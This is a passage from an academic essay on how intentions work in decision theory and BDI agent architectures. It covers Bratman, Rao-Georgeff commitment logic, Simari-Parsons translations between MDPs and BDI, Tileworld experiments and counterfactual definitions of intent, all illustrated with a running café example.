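Decision theorists can account for the time and effort that deliberation takes, as Russell and Subramanian do when they look for the best program a machine can run. But the best program for Ana might well store a plan and rarely reconsider it. She would then have something that plays the role of an intention, even if it consisted entirely of beliefs and desires. Cariani makes the same point about designing machines, where the separate role of intentions matters much more than what they consist of.

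A good habit can sometimes give a bad result. Suppose Ana usually does better by ignoring messages on her way to a café, but today she can see that changing her plan would be well worth the trouble. J. J. C. Smart raised a similar problem for utilitarians who defend a rule by its good consequences and then follow it when breaking it would clearly do more good, which he called "superstitious rule-worship". Bratman avoids this problem by limiting habits to less obvious cases. If it is obvious to Ana that changing her plan would be worth it, and she has no special reason to distrust her judgement, she should reconsider. He adds that the designer of a machine may not need this exception, since the designer can choose whatever habit works best in the long run.

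Bratman also denies that intending to do something is a further reason to do it. If it were, Ana could make a foolish choice reasonable just by making it. *Intention*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a remaining difficulty. If the general benefits of planning give Ana a reason to carry out each particular plan, her foolish choice gets some support. If they don't, the theory seems to recommend an irrational pattern of thought because it has good results. Bratman has since argued that consistent and coherent plans are also part of governing oneself, which is valuable for its own sake. Tenenbaum and others deny that intentions are subject to any separate requirements of this kind.

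Ties support Bratman's argument less here than they did against Davidson. They show that settling on an option differs from preferring it, but not that an ideal agent must stay settled on it. Once Ana has started along the river, taking the other street would mean walking back, so the two routes are no longer tied. In any problem with a limited number of steps, an agent who picks any of the best actions at each belief state does as well as possible.

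Past decisions can matter when an agent cannot rank her options. Suppose again that Ana values going to the near café at 5 and can place the value of going to the far one only between 4 and 6. She holds a voucher that she needs for the near café, and is willing to swap it for one for the far café because she prefers neither. Someone then offers to swap her back for a fee of 0.5. The near café less the fee is worth 4.5, which she can't rank against the far café either, so she may accept. She has then lost 0.5 through two swaps that each looked permissible. She would have avoided the loss if she had treated the first swap as final. An expected-utility maximiser never makes this pair of swaps at a loss, because her preferences are complete, but anyone who thinks that incomplete preferences can be rational has a reason to let past decisions count.

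Ana's preferences might also change temporarily. At home, she values the far café at 4 and the near one at 5. But a smell of baking at the corner might make the far café's coffee seem worth 14 to her instead of 10 until she walks on. At the corner, the far café is then worth 0.6 × 14 − 2 = 6.4, so if she recalculates, she will go there. Both before and after, she thinks this is a mistake that leaves her 1 worse off. If she foresees it, she can take another street, which is 0.3 worse for her, and get 4.7. If she can stick to her intention, she gets the full 5.

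The formula doesn't determine whether Ana should act on the utilities she has when she sets out or the different ones she has at the corner. The obvious reply is that she should act on the ones she has at the time, but the Ana who sets out would give something up to restrain the Ana at the corner. It is also unclear whether Bratman can tell her to keep walking, since at the corner the far café is obviously better in her own judgement. He could perhaps say that a passing craving is a special reason to distrust one's judgement.

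Even when Ana's preferences never change, she may lose out because other people can predict her. Suppose that a friend offers to join her at the near café, which would make it worth 5.8. If the friend goes there, Ana can still stop at the corner first. She would then go to the far café if she saw lights and join her friend if she didn't, which is worth

−0.5 + 0.62 × 6.71 + 0.38 × 5.8 = 5.86

If Ana recalculated, she would therefore leave her friend waiting 62 per cent of the time. Her friend, knowing this, would stay at home, and Ana would get only 5.56, the same as she would alone. If she could commit to the near café and her friend knew it, she would get 5.8.

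Bratman gives a similar example about lunch. We are more willing to make arrangements with people who don't easily reconsider, and someone starting a book needs to trust themselves in the same way. But Ana may care about her friend's feelings or want to be invited again, and either would give a maximiser a reason to turn up. The gain from commitment is clearest when no such reason remains by the time she has to act.

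Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle is the extreme case. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon that will make you ill but not kill you. You will have the money, or not, before it is time to drink, so by then you will have no reason to drink. Since you know this now, it seems you can't form the intention. In a version by Edward McClennen, a machine also checks whether you are capable of carrying out the intention. McClennen recommends being a "resolute" chooser, who forms the intention, gets the million and drinks the toxin. Someone who recalculates gets nothing, no matter how fast she thinks or how stable her preferences are.

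Bratman nevertheless sides with the recalculator. He thinks you should reconsider in the afternoon, because drinking would then be obviously pointless. Although he is the best-known defender of intentions, he gives up one of the clearest cases in which an ideal agent could profit from being bound by one.

### Intention as a persistent goal

None of this specifies exactly when an agent may drop an intention. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), gave a definition in formal logic that builds intentions out of goals that persist over time. An agent they call fanatically committed keeps a goal until she believes that she has achieved it or that it is impossible. An agent with a relativised commitment may also drop the goal when she believes that some other specified condition holds. For example, Ana might be committed to the near café unless she hears that the far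 one is open.

In one sense, this reduces intention to other attitudes. But Ana's goals and beliefs at nine o'clock don't determine whether she has a persistent goal. That depends on how her goals would change as her beliefs changed, which a single expected-utility calculation doesn't include.

The logic represents beliefs and goals by sets of possible worlds. Ana believes something if it is true in every world that is possible as far as she knows, and has it as a goal if it is true in every world she has chosen to aim for. Cohen and Levesque treat each world as a single line of events and require the goal worlds to be among the belief worlds. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, object that this gives agents too many goals. If Ana believes the sun will rise tomorrow, it rises in all her belief worlds and so in all her goal worlds, which makes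 the sunrise one of her goals.

Rao and Georgeff instead treat each world as a tree, with one past and a branching future. Several trees represent Ana's uncertainty about the facts, and the branches within each tree represent her choices. Each belief-accessible world has a corresponding goal-accessible world, which is the same tree with some branches removed. Each goal-accessible world has a corresponding intention-accessible world, which may have fewer branches still. For example, each of Ana's belief trees might include staying at home and going to either café. Her goal trees contain only the two cafés, and her intention trees contain only the one she has settled on. She can therefore intend only what she has as a goal and believes to be possible. There may also be goal and intention worlds that match no belief world, which lets her intend something without intending its side effects.

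### Three kinds of commitment

Rao and Georgeff then add rules for how long an intention lasts. Let φ be what the agent intends to bring about, such as drinking the far café's coffee. The rules all have the form

INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable [INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U *release*]

Here ◇φ means that φ is true sooner or later, "inevitable" means on every branch, "optional" means on at least one branch, and U means "until". An agent who intends φ to come about therefore keeps the intention at least until the release condition holds, whatever happens. The kinds of commitment differ only in that condition.

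| Commitment | Release condition | Ana finds that the far café has closed for good | Ana no longer wants coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | BEL(φ) | Keeps the intention | Keeps the intention |
| Single-minded | BEL(φ) or ¬BEL(optional ◇φ) | May drop it | Keeps the intention |
| Open-minded | BEL(φ) or ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ) | May drop it | May drop it |

An agent has to believe that what she intends is possible. If Ana is blindly committed, she can't stop intending to drink the coffee, so she can't believe that the café has closed for good. Rao and Georgeff also assume that nobody keeps an intention forever. It follows that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe that she has succeeded. As they point out, the proof doesn't depend on her ever acting on her intention. They get a more useful result for a single-minded agent who does only what she intends and doesn't lose the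 relevant beliefs. She too will come to believe that she has succeeded, and if her beliefs are true, she will actually have succeeded.

These rules don't mention probabilities. Suppose Ana sets out for the far café believing there is a 0.9 probability that it is open, then hears something that lowers the probability to 0.1. Going there is now worth −1, but under single-minded commitment she must still go, because getting the coffee remains possible. Under open-minded commitment she could change course only if she first gave up the goal, and the logic doesn't determine when she should do that. Rao and Georgeff left the questions of how agents form and reconsider intentions to other work. Researchers have since used simulated agents to compare ways of reconsidering intentions.

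### From a decision tree to intentions

In *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, another 1991 paper, Rao and Georgeff address how agents form intentions. They add probabilities and payoffs to their logic and show how to translate a decision tree into possible worlds.

A decision tree has branches for choices and branches for chance, and the recipe separates the two. For each chance node, we make one copy of the tree per outcome, remove the node from each copy, and connect the step before it to the step that follows that outcome. We repeat this until no chance nodes are left. Each copy is then a world, its probability is the product of the probabilities of the outcomes used to make it, and each path through it has a payoff.

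If Ana cannot look from the corner, her tree gives two worlds, one where the far café is open (probability 0.6) and one where it is closed. If she can look, it gives four, since the windows may also be lit or dark.

| World | Probability | Near | Far | Look, then near | Look, then far | Path that remains in the intention world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, lit | 0.54 | 5 | 8 | 4.5 | 7.5 | Look, then far |
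| Open, dark | 0.06 | 5 | 8 | 4.5 | 7.5 | Look, then near |
| Closed, lit | 0.08 | 5 | −2 | 4.5 | −2.5 | Look, then far |
| Closed, dark | 0.32 | 5 | −2 | 4.5 | −2.5 | Look, then near |

These are Ana's goal worlds. Her belief worlds have the same probabilities, but may also contain options she doesn't take seriously, such as staying at home. To get her intention worlds, we have to decide which branches to remove. We can't just keep the path with the highest payoff in each world, because she would then go straight to the far café whenever it is open, and she can't tell when it is. She has to make the same choice in worlds that look the same to her, so she also goes to the far café in the "closed, lit" world, where she ends up with −2.5.

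Rao and Georgeff therefore do the calculation on the original tree, where the order of the branches shows what she knows at each point. If she maximises expected value, she looks first, for

0.54 × 7.5 + 0.08 × (−2.5) + 0.38 × 4.5 = 5.56

which is the POMDP's answer. One of her resulting intentions is

INTEND(inevitable ◇(done(look) ∧ lit → ◇done(far)))

This means that on every branch, if she has looked and the windows are lit, she will go to the far café. She has a matching intention to go to the near one if they are dark. If she chose by the worst case instead, she would have an unconditional intention to go straight to the near café, since any other plan could leave her with less than 5.

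Rao and Georgeff's example has the same structure. A politician can keep a safe seat in the House of Representatives, worth 200, or run for the Senate, worth 300 if he wins and 100 if he loses. He can also commission a poll first. If he follows the worst-case rule, he intends to run for the House regardless of any poll. If he maximizes expected value, he intends to commission the poll, then run for the Senate if most people approve and for the House if they don't.

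In this translation, beliefs and desires determine the choice, and the intention only records the result. It doesn't record the margin, so Ana's intention worlds would be the same if looking had beaten the near café by 3 instead of 0.56. The intention makes a difference afterwards, when it limits the next decision. Rao and Georgeff note that if the politician already intended to stand for the Senate, his tree would have no branches for the House. Until it limits a later decision, Ana's pair of conditional intentions does little more than a policy would, since both match an action to each thing she might see.

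## Can intentions be translated into policies, and back?

Ana's two conditional intentions match an action to each thing she might see, as a policy does. Simari and Parsons (2006), in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, worked out a general way to translate intentions into policies and back. Their translation suggests that an agent with intentions can in principle act as well as one with the best policy. But when outcomes are uncertain, the translation works only if the agent has already solved the problem that the policy solves, and it doesn't determine when Ana should give up an intention.

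### Two descriptions of one agent

Simari and Parsons describe two agents in the same world, using lists of parts from *On Partially Observable MDPs and BDI Models* (Schut, Wooldridge and Parsons, 2002).

| | MDP agent | BDI agent |
|---|---|---|
| The world | States, actions, transitions | The same |
| Where the agent is | A probability distribution over states | Beliefs |
| What it wants | Rewards | Desires |
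| What it will do | Policies | Intentions, with one component that chooses them (deliberation) and another that finds the means |

The probability distribution and the beliefs both serve to identify the current state. Simari and Parsons also set aside rewards and desires, on the grounds that these only help to determine policies and intentions, respectively. The remaining task is to relate policies to intentions.

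They define an intention as a state that the agent has committed to reaching. To get there, she makes an "i-plan", a fixed sequence of actions ψ₁, ψ₂, …, ψₚ that she expects to take her from her present state s₀ through the states s₁, s₂ and so on to the intended one. The plan obeys a policy π if

π(sᵢ₋₁) = ψᵢ for every *i* from 1 to *p*

A plan obeys a policy if the two give the same action at each state the agent expects to pass through. Suppose the far café is certainly open, and Ana plans to walk to the corner and then on to the café. Her plan obeys her policy if the policy's action at home is to walk to the corner and its action at the corner is to walk to the café. The policy also gives an action for places she doesn't expect to be, such as the park, which the plan doesn't cover.

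Simari and Parsons then state three propositions about when a BDI agent's plans obey an optimal policy.

1. The agent can see the state, and each action has only one possible result. If she always chooses the intention with the highest reward and the plan with the highest reward, her plans obey the policy.
2. The agent can see the state, but actions may have several results. Her plans obey the policy if her choices of intention and plan both maximise expected utility.
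3. The agent can't see the state. The second proposition still holds if belief states replace states.

The proofs are short. In the first, the policy and the agent's choices of intention and plan both lead her to the best state by the best path. This assumes the same tie-breaking rule for both when two paths are equally good. The second proof repeats the argument with expected utility, and the third applies the second to belief states.

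Even the first proposition holds only if an intention's reward accounts for the effort of achieving it. Suppose the far café is certainly open, but the walk there reduces Ana's reward by 7 instead of 2. If she chose her intention by the coffee alone, she would commit to the far café for a net gain of 3, while the best policy would take her to the near one for 5. Simari and Parsons see this difficulty in the second case. A typical BDI agent settles on an end before looking for the means, so it has to choose the best end without having considered how hard each one is to reach.

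### Why a fixed sequence is not enough

The second and third propositions have a more serious problem, which appears once Ana can look at the windows from the corner. Her best policy, with an expected utility of 5.56, is to look, then go to the far café if the lights are on and the near one if they are off. A fixed sequence of actions cannot include this rule, and the sequences available to her have lower expected utilities.

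| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Go to the near café | 5 |
| Look, then go to the near café | 4.5 |
| Go to the far café | 4 |
| Look, then go to the far café | 3.5 |

An agent who chose the best of these would go straight to the near café and never look, because a fixed sequence can't make use of what she sees. She has chosen the plan with the highest expected utility, but it departs from the optimal policy. This contradicts the third proposition. It also contradicts the second, because Ana's problem is an ordinary MDP with uncertain results once we treat her belief states as its states.

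The propositions hold if we assume that Ana gives looking a value of 5.56 because she expects to choose again at the corner. But to calculate that value, she has to work out what she would do after each observation. That means solving the POMDP, so her plan only copies part of a solution she already has.

Simari and Parsons largely accept this. They point out that nobody needs to build intentions from an optimal policy, since an agent that has the policy can follow it. They take their result to show that the BDI model is not inherently worse than an MDP, and that BDI agents fall short in practice because their plans come from a designer's knowledge of the domain instead of from an optimal policy. That seems right for agents that replan whenever something unexpected happens, but the result doesn't show that choosing an end first and then a sequence of means is a good way to find out what to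 do.

Their procedure for extracting a plan from a policy has the same limitation. It follows the policy from the current state, assumes that each action has its most likely result, and stops at a state that is better than those around it, which becomes the intention. For Ana, it would assume that she sees lights (probability 0.62) and produce the plan "look, then go to the far café". This plan matches her policy if she does see lights, but if she followed it regardless of what she saw, she would get only 3.5 on average. Simari and Parsons note that without the assumption about likely results, the procedure would produce a tree. Ana's tree would contain both of the conditional intentions from Rao and Georgeff's translation.

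In *A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching*, Rens and Moodley (2018) report that Pereira and colleagues presented an algorithm in 2008 that extracts BDI-style rules for every contingency from an optimal POMDP policy. The agent then doesn't have to plan while acting, but it has to store all the rules, and somebody has to solve a new POMDP whenever the model of the world changes.

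Researchers can also look for intentions in the policy of an agent they did not design. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) likewise represents an intention as reaching a goal in an MDP, with no time limit, and defines what counts as evidence of intentional behaviour in a policy.

### From a plan to a policy

To go the other way, Simari and Parsons invent rewards that rise along the plan. If the plan ψ has utility U(ψ), its *i*-th step gets the value

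val(sᵢ₋₁, ψᵢ) = i × U(ψ)

and every action that isn't part of the plan gets 0. Take Ana's plan to walk to the corner and then to the far café, and let its utility be 1. The first step gets 1 and the second gets 2. Value iteration, a standard method for solving MDPs, then works outwards from these numbers to give values to all the other states. If Ana finds herself in the park, the resulting policy should lead her back to her route. The method can also combine several plans by putting them in order and continuing the count from one to the next.

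An agent can start using such a policy before value iteration has finished. At first the policy covers only the states on the plan, and an agent that strays will return to the plan by the shortest route even if there is a better way to its goal. With each round of calculation, the policy covers more states and such detours become less likely. This could help when a problem is too large to solve from scratch but someone who knows the domain can supply a few good plans.

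Simari and Parsons claim that the policy always conforms to the plans, meaning that it gives the same actions along them, but their proof has a gap. Suppose Ana's discount is 0.9, her trip ends when she reaches the café, and she can walk home again from the corner. Following the plan is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. If she instead walks back and forth between home and the corner forever, she collects the first reward every second step, which is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 5.26. Value iteration would therefore keep her pacing instead of sending her to the café. We can avoid this by having her take the action with the highest immediate value while on the route, and using value iteration only for the states off it.

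A policy made this way describes the agent at a single moment, so it is out of date if Ana changes her mind about the café. To cover all her possible intentions, Simari and Parsons suggest working out what she would decide in every state and recording the action. They admit that this would take at least as much computation as solving the MDP directly, and consider it only of theoretical interest.

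Recording what Ana would decide in every state also leaves out commitment, because it treats her as if she deliberated afresh each time. If she sticks to her intentions, what she does at the corner depends on where she is, what she believes and which café she has already chosen. A policy can represent this only if we add her current intention to the state. We would then have a rule for every combination of state and intention, including when to switch intentions.

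Real BDI plans are usually less detailed than these sequences. A robot might plan to go from one room to another without deciding where in each room to walk. Simari and Parsons suggest that such plans could show which states of an MDP to group together. A planner could then choose one policy for moving between rooms and separate policies for moving within them. Finding each policy would be a smaller problem than solving the whole MDP. Simari and Parsons had not yet tested this idea.

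### The Tileworld comparison

The practical argument for BDI agents is that they can act in worlds too large for finding the best policy to be feasible. Simari and Parsons tested this in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, two years before their translation. Earlier experiments had only compared BDI agents with one another, so nobody knew how far the agents fell short of the best possible performance.

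The test used Tileworld, an environment that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced in 1990. In the original, an agent on a grid scores points by pushing tiles into holes, which appear and disappear. Simari and Parsons used a simpler version without tiles, where the agent scores by moving to a hole. The agent always knows where it is and where all the holes are.

On an *n* × *n* grid, the agent can be in any of *n*² squares, and each square either has a hole or doesn't, so there are *n*² × 2^(*n*²) states. There are 4,608 states when *n* is 3, and 838,860,800 when *n* is 5, which was about the most an ordinary computer could handle. A 7 × 7 grid has more than 10¹⁶ states, and a 20 × 20 grid has about 10¹²³. A BDI agent doesn't need to consider all these states, because it picks a hole and plans a route to it.

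Simari and Parsons couldn't find the best policy for the larger grids, so they approximated it in several ways. One was to let the MDP agent consider only the nearest one, two or three holes. With three holes, a 7 × 7 grid has fewer than a million states. Another was to combine the solutions of four overlapping 4 × 4 grids into a 7 × 7 window that moved with the agent. They measured the proportion of holes that each agent reached, with 20 runs at each rate of change.

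On the 7 × 7 grid, the best approximation, which used the three nearest holes, beat the BDI agent even when the BDI agent could replan instantly. On the 20 × 20 grid, the BDI agent did far better when holes changed slowly and was never worse, even though it now had to spend two time steps on each plan. The two agents performed almost equally well at the fastest rates of change, when holes often vanished before either agent could reach them.

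In the second comparison, the BDI agent could see the whole grid, whereas the agent with the moving window could see only three squares in each direction. The result therefore shows that a rough plan using all the information can beat a more careful one using a small part of it, but not that an MDP planner with the same information would lose. The comparison also didn't test partial observability, because the state was fully observable and only the approximations hid some of it.

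Simari and Parsons called the results preliminary and their approximations somewhat crude. Planners have improved greatly since 2004. Hoerger and colleagues' planner, for example, can handle a map with far more possible states than the 7 × 7 grid. In *On the Problem of Comparing Two Models for Rational Decision Making*, Parsons and Simari proposed judging BDI agents against the optimum set by models such as POMDPs. That still seems sensible, but the problem size at which BDI agents start to do better depends on the planners available.

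### When to reconsider

A BDI agent's performance also depends on how often it reconsiders its plans. In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared fixed strategies in Tileworld. A bold agent reconsidered only after finishing its current plan, a cautious agent reconsidered at every step, and others did so after a set number of steps. Cariani, reviewing these experiments, reports that bold agents did best when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time on deliberation, and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

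A fixed timetable for reconsidering intentions doesn't depend on what has happened. Pollack and Ringuette's agent instead reconsidered when a new hole was worth more than its current target by a set number of points. This works for an agent that simply wants a high score. But an agent that needs only two more points should go for a nearby hole worth two, even if it is already on its way to a distant one worth ten.

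An agent also needs to notice when its current plan is going badly. Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues, in *Intention reconsideration in theory and practice*, describe a simulated robot called Milou that has to collect potato crisps from rooms A and B and take them to a laboratory. Milou sets off for A and finds the main door closed. The only other door is at the end of a long corridor that is usually full of boxes. Milou's navigation system continually rates the adequacy of its current plan from 0 to 1. The rating falls to 0 at the closed door and recovers only to 0.2 once the system finds the other route. The low rating prompts the robot to reconsider, and it decides to visit B first and return to A later. The ratings aren't probabilities, because they use fuzzy logic to combine factors such as how easy the route is and whether the plan's assumptions still hold. But they let the robot drop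 an intention that has become difficult without being impossible, which Rao and Georgeff's rules for single-minded commitment don't allow.

Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, apply decision theory directly to the question. Their agent repeatedly observes the world, updates its beliefs, and decides whether to reconsider. If it does, it generates options, chooses its intentions from them, and makes a new plan if the old one no longer fits. It then carries out the next step of its plan. To decide whether to reconsider, the agent treats deliberation as one more action, with a value of

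U(deliberate) = expected improvement in the next action − penalty for the time taken

and deliberates only if this is positive. Ana's telephone call had to pass the same test.

The agent can't know exactly how much deliberation would improve its next action without actually deliberating, so it has to estimate. In Tileworld, Schut and Wooldridge give it a simple rule, which is to reconsider when

distance to the intended hole > average distance to a square / estimated number of new holes

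Suppose the intended hole is six steps away and the average square is ten steps away. The agent knows how often holes appear, but not where or when. If it estimates that one hole has appeared since it last deliberated, it keeps going, because 10 is more than 6. If it estimates two, it reconsiders, because 10/2 is less than 6.

Schut and Wooldridge compared this adaptive agent with a bold and a cautious one on a 20 × 20 grid. They varied the rate of change from 1 to 80 and the time needed to make a plan from 0 to 4 steps. When planning took no time, the bold agent beat the cautious one up to a rate of change of about 28 and lost to it at higher rates. The adaptive agent beat both at every rate. When planning took four steps, the cautious agent's performance fell the most, and the adaptive agent reached about as many holes as the bold one with far fewer moves. The score didn't count moves,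 so whether the adaptive agent was better in that case depends on whether moving uses up anything of value.

Oddly, the adaptive agent was less committed to its plans the longer planning took. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change while an agent is planning, so it needs to replan sooner. But slow planning also makes each replanning more wasteful, which is a reason to do it less often. Their general formula includes a penalty for this, but the Tileworld rule does not. That omission may partly explain why the agent's commitment fell.

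Cariani criticises the rule more broadly. The average distance to a square is greatest when the agent is near the edge of the grid, so the agent is more likely to keep its plans there, for reasons that have little to do with how good they are. The rule also ignores how many points the holes are worth and how close the new ones are. He thinks calling the rule reasoning about reasoning adds little, because the agent is only running a basic test on its surroundings.

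His own proposal, from 2024, makes such easy checks the basis of the theory. In the formal version, he calls anything that affects how desirable an option is a "determinant", such as a hole's points or its distance. An agent reconsiders if, for at least one easily checked determinant *dᵢ*,

dᵢ(alternative) − dᵢ(current intention) > τᵢ

where τᵢ is a threshold for that determinant. The alternative also has to answer the same question as the current intention. A new hole competes with the hole the agent is heading for, and not with its intention to recharge its battery later. Pollack and Ringuette's rule is then a special case, with points as the only determinant.

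The rule takes little computation and applies to many tasks, but it works badly for Ana. She has settled on the near café when a friend tells her that the far one is definitely open, and switching would now gain her 3. The coffee at the far café was already better by 4 before the news, so the far café passes the test every time she checks if her threshold for coffee is below 4, and never if it is higher. The news only makes the far café as certain to be open as the near one, so with these two determinants it doesn't affect whether she reconsiders.

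Cariani introduces his rule as a response to new prospects, but the formal version doesn't require the alternative to be new. Requiring that something has recently changed would deal with this case. A designer could also add a determinant that combines the quality of the coffee with the probability of getting it, but that comes close to calculating expected utility, which the rule was meant to avoid. Cariani calls for simulations that compare his proposal with the others.

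### A design that combines the two

Some researchers have built agents that combine BDI and POMDP methods instead of translating one kind of agent into the other. Rens and Moodley's design uses BDI ideas to decide which goals to pursue and a POMDP to decide how to pursue them. The agent keeps a belief state, a set of current intentions, and a number for each goal that measures how strongly it desires that goal.

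1. It acts, observes something, and updates its belief state by Bayes' rule.
2. It works out how satisfied each goal is, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaging over the states it might be in.
3. It raises its desire for each goal that isn't currently an intention. The increase is the goal's weight, which the designer chooses, multiplied by how far the goal is from being satisfied.
4. It adds the most strongly desired goal to its intentions, as long as that goal is compatible with those it already has.
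5. It drops an intention if its satisfaction has improved too little over the last few steps, unless this is its only intention. It can replace even its only intention if progress has stalled and it desires an incompatible goal more.
6. When it has finished its current plan, it looks in a library for one that suits its intentions and beliefs. If it finds none, it computes a conditional plan a few steps deep and stores it for later use.

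In the last step, the agent chooses the plan that best satisfies its current intentions, weighted by importance, after subtracting penalties for its actions. The plan is a small POMDP policy with a branch for each possible observation, so it can contain Ana's rule about the lights.

For example, suppose Ana intends to get coffee and also has a library book to return. Her desire for coffee is 3, and it stays at 3 while she walks to the café because getting coffee is already an intention. Her desire to return the book starts at 1 and has a weight of 0.4, so it rises by 0.4 at each step. After six steps it is 3.4, and returning the book becomes the goal she desires most. If the library is on her way, she adds returning the book to her intentions. If the library is in the other direction and the designer has marked the two goals as incompatible, she carries on to the café unless she has stopped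 making progress.

An intention here works as a temporary reward function. When the agent computes a plan, it ignores goals that aren't intentions, however much it desires them. As a result, two agents with the same belief state and the same long-term goals can act differently if they have different intentions. The agent therefore has to remember its intentions, desire levels and recent progress as well as its belief state, which is all it would need to remember in a standard POMDP.

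Rens and Moodley tested the design without the plan library in two simulations, with ten trials for each setting. In the first, an agent on a 6 × 6 grid had to visit the four corners and collect twelve scattered items. With all the weight on collecting, it picked up 11 items on average. With the weight divided equally among the five goals, it visited each corner between two and three times but collected only 0.6 items. In the second, the agent had to keep a battery pack within a range of voltages while also charging the batteries. With equal weights, it kept the pack within range 66 per cent of the time if it could pursue both goals at once, and 54 per cent if it had to alternate between them.

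These results show that a designer can steer the agent by changing the weights, although the effect isn't always proportional. Rens and Moodley didn't compare the agent with an ordinary POMDP planner that had all the goals in a single reward function, so it is unclear what the agent gained from having intentions. Kim Bauters and colleagues introduced a more modest combination, AgentSpeak+, in 2015. Its agents mostly follow plans written by people, but a plan can call on a POMDP planner where its writer didn't know in advance what would be best.

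### Learning and the choice of intentions

Many designers now have agents learn some of these steps from data. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys 98 papers that use machine learning in BDI agents or in agents with a similar structure. Half of the papers use large language models, often storing the agent's beliefs as text and having the model write a plan.

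The work is unevenly distributed. Of the 98 papers, 81 deal with representing beliefs, planning, or both. Only seven deal with revising beliefs, and most of those convert sensor readings into beliefs without resolving conflicts between them. Three papers use learning to filter options into intentions, and none uses it to generate the options. The numbers depend on how Agiollo and Omicini classified agents whose designers never mentioned beliefs, desires or intentions, but the imbalance is too large for those choices to explain.

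Agiollo and Omicini suggest that researchers avoid generating options because learned models are unreliable and hard to check. In many of the newer agents, a single model turns a description of the situation into a plan, and any choice of intention is made inside that model. They object that nobody can then examine what the agent has committed to, or check it for conflicts with its other commitments. They would like future agents to state their intentions explicitly, perhaps with a learned model proposing them and a symbolic program checking them.

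## Can intention be defined by what an agent would have done otherwise?

Few agents keep an explicit list of their intentions, so an observer usually has to infer them from the agents' choices. The observer cannot assume that agents intend everything they expect their choices to bring about. A patient who has a tooth filled expects pain but does not intend it, although the pain and the repaired tooth follow from the same choice. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which takes its account of intention from Cohen and Levesque, likewise holds that agents need not intend all the side effects they expect.

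Expected utility doesn't show which outcomes an agent intends. If a repaired tooth is worth 20 to a patient and the pain −5, having the filling is worth 15 and staying at home 0, but the total of 15 doesn't show whether she went for the repair or the pain. We also can't define what she intends as whatever has positive utility. She dislikes the injection but intends to have it because it makes the filling bearable, and she may enjoy a magazine in the waiting room without having come to read it.

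### If the outcome were coming anyway

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) proposes that an agent intends an outcome when she would act differently if she were going to get it anyway. A patient having a tooth filled intends to have it repaired, because she would stay at home if it were about to heal by itself. She doesn't intend the pain of the filling, because she would still have the tooth filled if she were going to be in pain whatever she did.

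Their definition makes this precise. An agent who does *a* intends to affect the variables in *O* if and only if there is a set *O′* containing *O* such that

(a) Σₖ P(k) U(a, k) ≤ max Σₖ P(k) U(a′ with O′ as under a, k)

(b) Σₖ P(k) U(a, k) > max Σₖ P(k) U(a′ with O\* as under a, k), for every strict subset O\* of O′

Here *k* ranges over the situations the agent considers possible, each made up of a causal model and some background facts. Both maxima are over the actions *a′* in a reference set, REF(*a*), which contains the alternatives we compare with *a*. "With *O′* as under *a*" means that the agent does *a′*, but we set every variable in *O′* to the value it would have had if she had done *a*. Condition (a) requires that some alternative would be at least as good as *a* if everything in *O′* turned out the same way regardless. Condition (b) requires that no proper subset of *O′* satisfies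 (a).

Suppose Ana wants one cup of coffee. She knows that the far café is open and that puddles on the way there will soak her shoes, which lowers her utility by 0.5. Going there is worth 7.5, and going to the near café is worth 5. If a friend were going to bring her a cup of the far café's coffee wherever she went, going to the near café would be worth 10 − 1 = 9. She intends to get the far café's coffee because she would no longer walk there if she were going to get it anyway.

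If her shoes were going to get wet either way, the near café would be worth 4.5, and she would still go to the far one. Fixing both the coffee and the shoes makes the near café better, at 8.5, but fixing the coffee alone is enough, so (b) excludes the shoes.

When an action may turn out in several ways, we also need to know which result the agent intends. A surgeon who operates on a dangerous tumour intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient to die, even if that happens. So in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's second definition, the intended result must be one with the highest expected utility among the values of *O* that the agent thinks *a* might produce. They concede that this sounds odd when that result is unlikely, since someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win rather than intends to. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to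 include oblique intent*, objects that an agent may act for an outcome that is good enough but not the best possible.

The definitions also have to deal with accidents. In a well-known example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The plan agitates him so much that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis didn't intend to hit the pedestrian, because given what he believed about him, he would rather have missed him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat Davidson's climber differently. They hold that an agent intends an action only if another was possible, and that the climber had no alternative when his grip loosened. The same difficulty seems to arise in deciding whether he had an alternative, since our reason for saying he had none is that the thought caused the movement in the wrong way.

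### More reasons than one

The definition includes the set *O′* because people often have several reasons for a choice. Suppose that the shoes stay dry, and that a friend whose company is worth 6 to Ana is waiting at the far café. Going there is now worth 14. If she would get the far café's coffee wherever she went, the near café would be worth 9, and she would still go to the far one to see her friend. If her friend would join her wherever she went, the near café would be worth 11, and she would still go to the far one for the coffee. Neither outcome passes the test alone, but with both fixed, the near café is worth 15 and she would go there instead, so she intends both outcomes.

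Asking what Ana would do *without* an outcome gives a different answer. If her friend weren't there, she would still go to the far café, for a utility of 8, so this test would not count seeing her friend as intended. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), Ashton's companion paper, loosely summarises counterfactual definitions as asking this second question, whether the best policy would change if the outcome were unobtainable. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version does better here because it counts seeing her friend, which Ana surely intends.

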